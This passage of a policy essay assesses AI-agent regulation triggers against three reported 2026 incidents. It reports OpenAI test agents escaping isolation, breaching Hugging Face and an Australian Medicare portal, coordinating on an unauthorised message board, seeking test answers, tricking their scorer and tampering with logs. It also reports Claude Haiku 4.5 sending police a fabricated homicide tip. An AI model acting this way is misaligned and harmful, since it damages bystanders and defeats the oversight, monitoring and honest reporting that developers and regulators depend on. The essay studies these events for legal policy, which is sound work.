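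His concern applies especially to the decision whether effects are significant. Under the environmental statute, a public agency makes that decision and a court can review it, but the provider of an AI agent might make it privately, as employers did under New York City's hiring law. Unlike a railway, which stays much as its planners described it, an agent can also gain new connections at any time, so the law would have to specify which ones require a new assessment.

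## Which triggers would have applied before the incidents of 2026

A duty to assess an agent's effects helps only if it applies before the agent acts. In the summer of 2026, agents at two AI companies affected computers and websites that their developers had not meant them to affect. These incidents allow a rough test of the five triggers. A trigger would have applied in time if the fact it depends on was true, and someone could have known it, before anything went wrong.

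### Three incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. Both ran with fewer of the usual refusals to help with hacking. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, writes that an internal research model drove most of the activity. The agents' permitted influence was small, since they could work inside an isolated environment and install software packages through an internal server but had no direct internet access.

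The agents left that environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They also used four accounts on other online services.

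METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board. The investigation was thorough for its length, but three people did it in six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

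Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity. But Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* relays a Reuters report that the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until several days later. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

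The second incident happened earlier but became known later. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes its task as health research, so its permitted influence was presumably limited to reading public information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts four affected government systems. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation records, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

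The third incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic already sold to customers. On 18 July, Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted the page's form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

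Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model's permitted influence therefore included submitting many forms on the live web. The police system marked the model's homicide tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

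### The incidents against the five triggers

| Incident | Technique | Influence | Decision | Compute or developer size | Autonomy or permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Only if the assessor assumed the isolation could fail | No | Yes, very probably both | Autonomy yes, permissions no |
| Medicare portal, June | Yes | Yes, unless the assessor treated the agent as read-only | No | Size yes, compute probably | Autonomy probably, permissions no |
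| Philadelphia police, July | Yes | Yes | No | Size yes, compute uncertain | Yes to both |

**Technique.** All three entries are "yes" because every agent ran on a language model that a developer had trained on data. Supporters use technique to separate AI from ordinary software, and it does that here. But a vast number of agents that did nothing wrong also run on such models, so technique would have given a regulator no reason to look at these particular runs.

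**Decision.** None of the agents was assessing a person for a loan, a job or treatment. The Medicare agent worked on a health topic but decided nothing about a patient. The false tip could have misled detectives, and the AI Act lists some police uses as high-risk, but Anthropic did not intend its model for any of them. Missing these incidents is weak evidence against decision tests, because their supporters designed them for credit and hiring rather than for break-ins.

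**Compute and developer size.** Training a 2024 Meta model took nearly 4 × 10^25 operations, so OpenAI's most capable models of 2026 have very probably passed 10^26. The Medicare entry assumes the agent ran on one of OpenAI's larger models. Haiku 4.5 could be above or below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but a rule like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would have covered it either way because it applies to a developer as a whole.

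Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to lead to notification and testing, and the Hugging Face attack began during a test of this kind. A law that required more tests of dangerous capabilities would have created more occasions for the same accident, unless it also set standards for isolating and monitoring those tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, as was its normal practice at the time. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

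**Influence.** If the regulator had scored OpenAI's agents by permitted influence on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, the agents might have needed only basic controls, as System D's agents would. Scoring them by attainable influence would have led to stricter controls only if the assessor doubted that the environment was isolated. There was good reason to doubt it, because OpenAI had told the agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. But an assessor who knew only that the company considered the environment "highly isolated" might have accepted that.

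The Medicare agent is easier to classify, provided that the assessor looked at its live connection rather than the word "research". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated an older model with a web browser E.3, while an agent that can only observe gets E.0. To classify Haiku 4.5, the assessor only needed to know that it could submit forms on live websites.

**Autonomy and permissions.** OpenAI's agents pursued their goal for days without a human approving each step. Osogami's limit on consecutive actions would have stopped them at some point. He would also count the actions of cooperating agents together, but OpenAI would probably have counted each agent alone, because it had put them in separate environments and had no reason to expect a shared message board. A permissions trigger would have missed the agents because their action space was formally so narrow.

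Haiku 4.5 chose its own tasks and could submit forms without approval, so both versions of the trigger cover it. But Osogami's limit would not have prevented the tip, because the tip was a single action.

An inspector who read the settings would therefore have worried more about Anthropic's run than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's agents did far more damage. Ranking the runs by training compute would have correctly put OpenAI's first. Permitted influence is a reasonable guide to what a weak model will do, because such a model has few ways of going beyond its permissions, but for a highly capable agent it mostly reflects what the developer hopes will happen.

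Sometimes the gap between permitted and attainable influence comes from a simple mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment had been connected by mistake. An assessor who read only the instructions would have recorded almost no influence, but trying the connection before the test would have revealed the problem. At least this part of attainable influence is therefore easy to check.

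### What three public cases cannot settle

The table covers only three incidents, involving two developers, and they are known because those developers or their victims disclosed them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The table might look different if it included the other 50 or so.

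The table also doesn't show how many harmless runs each trigger would have covered. It shows only which triggers would have missed an incident, so a law that applied to every computer program would score three out of three.

To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no incident as serious as the four it already knew about. Many of the scanned transcripts came from settings with no route to the internet, so four in 481 million is not a useful accident rate. Still, the result suggests that a trigger covering every run would mostly create unnecessary work.

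The selection of cases is biased against the decision trigger in particular, because break-ins make the news, while a person wrongly refused a loan by a program like System A, the bank's credit scorer, may never find out why. All three cases also arose in developers' own testing or training, so they are poor evidence about firms that deploy agents in ordinary business, as the owner of System C does with its invoice agent.

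Hindsight affects the table too. It is easy to write "only if the assessor assumed the isolation could fail" now that the isolation has failed. In June 2026, the assessor would have had to judge how likely a failure was, for this environment and many others, with no earlier example of this scale.

### How EU and California law treat testing

Even an accurate trigger has no effect if the law does not yet apply. Leaving aside which country's courts would have jurisdiction, EU and California law treat tests like these differently.

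Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never meant to put its prototype on the market and intended to test it in a laboratory setting. The prototype would therefore probably have fallen within the exclusion, which would depend on the purpose of the test rather than on the real effects that concerned Hugging Face.

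The duties for models with systemic risk could, however, apply to GPT-5.6 Sol once OpenAI had placed it on the EU market. These duties extend to risk from a model's development, and the EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to manage that risk throughout the model's life. The same test could therefore involve one model covered by these duties and a more capable one that was not. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so the exclusion for tests before release would not apply. But unless the model counted as one with systemic risk, Anthropic's duties would mainly concern documentation and copyright.

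The Council of Europe's treaty handles this better in principle, because its exemption for research before release depends on what the tests could affect, and therefore on attainable influence. But it leaves each government to work out how a developer would show that a test qualifies.

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of those risks. The law had been in force for more than five months when the Medicare incident happened, so its trigger already applied to OpenAI.

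Its duties are much narrower than its coverage. A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could have met every requirement without considering a break-in after which another company lost some data and spent a week on repairs.

SB 53 also requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the incidents on its list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but the list also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI's agents tried to trick the program that scored them and to tamper with logs, so the Hugging Face attack arguably qualifies. California's rules,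 unlike the EU's, cover what happens inside the laboratory, but the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents probably fall outside the list.

### When the developers found out

An agent's actual influence is known only after it acts, sometimes months later. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare access, and Anthropic took ten to find the false tip. One of Anthropic's four connected tests took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

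The Medicare incident happened 19 days before the start of the period that METR investigated. It might have served as a warning if OpenAI had noticed it at once, but the company found it only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its records.

A duty to report actual influence is still worthwhile because other developers and regulators can learn from each case. But a deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives the developer little reason to look for incidents. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. This would help if regulators also required companies to review the logs promptly. Anthropic has gone further and switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring works.

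A regulator has to decide whether to license a model before seeing what it does, so it must forecast the model's behavior. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe releases. Anthropic has suggested limiting such a power to models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

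That is an influence trigger with a numerical threshold, but the threshold applies to a prediction. None of the three incidents came anywhere near it. A power to block releases would also not have applied to OpenAI's prototype, which the company never intended to release.

### Shavell's conditions

The economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when it is better to regulate a risky activity in advance and when to let victims sue. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

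Suppose a developer plans a test with a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so it is worth spending $6 million on isolation that would prevent it. A developer that expects to pay for the whole loss will spend the money. If it has only $400 million, its expected payment is at most $4 million, and the isolation looks too expensive. The isolation also looks too expensive to a rich developer if victims would trace the harm to it only half the time, because its expected payment is then $5 million. In both cases a rule that requires the isolation works better than the threat of a lawsuit.

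Developers know their own models and test environments much better than a regulator does, which is usually a reason to favour liability over regulation. A regulator that wrote detailed rules for isolation would probably get some of them wrong. But for weeks OpenAI and Anthropic did not know what their agents had done, and neither could account for a risk it had not noticed. A regulator that received reports from every laboratory might soon know more than any single developer about how often isolation fails.

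Whether a company can pay for harm depends on the size of the harm. OpenAI can easily pay for the damage at Hugging Face, but no company could fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. This is one of the best arguments for regulating frontier models in advance. Ability to pay also matters for small firms, and the one that owns System C might go bankrupt before it had paid for a serious mistake.

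These incidents are most informative about the chance of escaping a lawsuit. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the Australian government and the Philadelphia police learned what had happened because the developers told them. Neither could have sued over an event it did not know about. A company that expects that those it harms won't find out has less incentive to be careful and a reason not to search its logs. Mandatory logging and disclosure would therefore make liability work better, with or without a licensing scheme.

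Liability costs less than advance regulation, because courts deal only with the cases that go wrong, while a regulator would have to examine many harmless tests. This is a reason to keep advance duties few and apply them to tests that could do serious damage.

Together, the conditions support lawsuits for moderate losses to victims who can identify the developer, as at Hugging Face, and advance rules for harms that are too large to pay for or too hard to trace. Shavell thought the two should often be used together, since neither reliably produces enough care alone.

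### Suing over what an agent did

*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes. Intent is probably part of the difficulty, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

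Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader draft called the CLAIM Act in October. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm that their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties matter because Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and the Australian agency were bystanders to the tests that affected them, so they would not usually have a contract claim against the developer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that a leading Senate Democrat published a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks on the same day. Shavell's conditions support handling those risks separately from liability.

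Making it easier to sue would help some of these victims more than others. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and it could price that work. The Australian government could claim the cost of its investigation. The Philadelphia police would struggle to show any loss from a message in a spam folder, although the next false tip might send detectives after an innocent person. A trigger based on actual harm would not cover near misses, however much they reveal about an agent.

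On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. According to Xinhua, he sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Both are existing law, and neither depends on training compute, technique or the definition of an agent. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices.

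*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point is a fair complaint about who should be regulated, but it also suggests that the risk was known. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). A court will have to separate what OpenAI knew before July from what it discovered later, including the Medicare incident.

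The financial penalty may be small. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer who saw one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices.

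The orders California has requested could matter more than the money. A judge who found a public nuisance could use evidence from the last incident to make OpenAI change how it runs its tests before another one happens. The order would be based on detailed findings about real events, which a licensing authority rarely has. But it would bind only OpenAI, so a competitor could keep running the same kind of test until its own agents got out.
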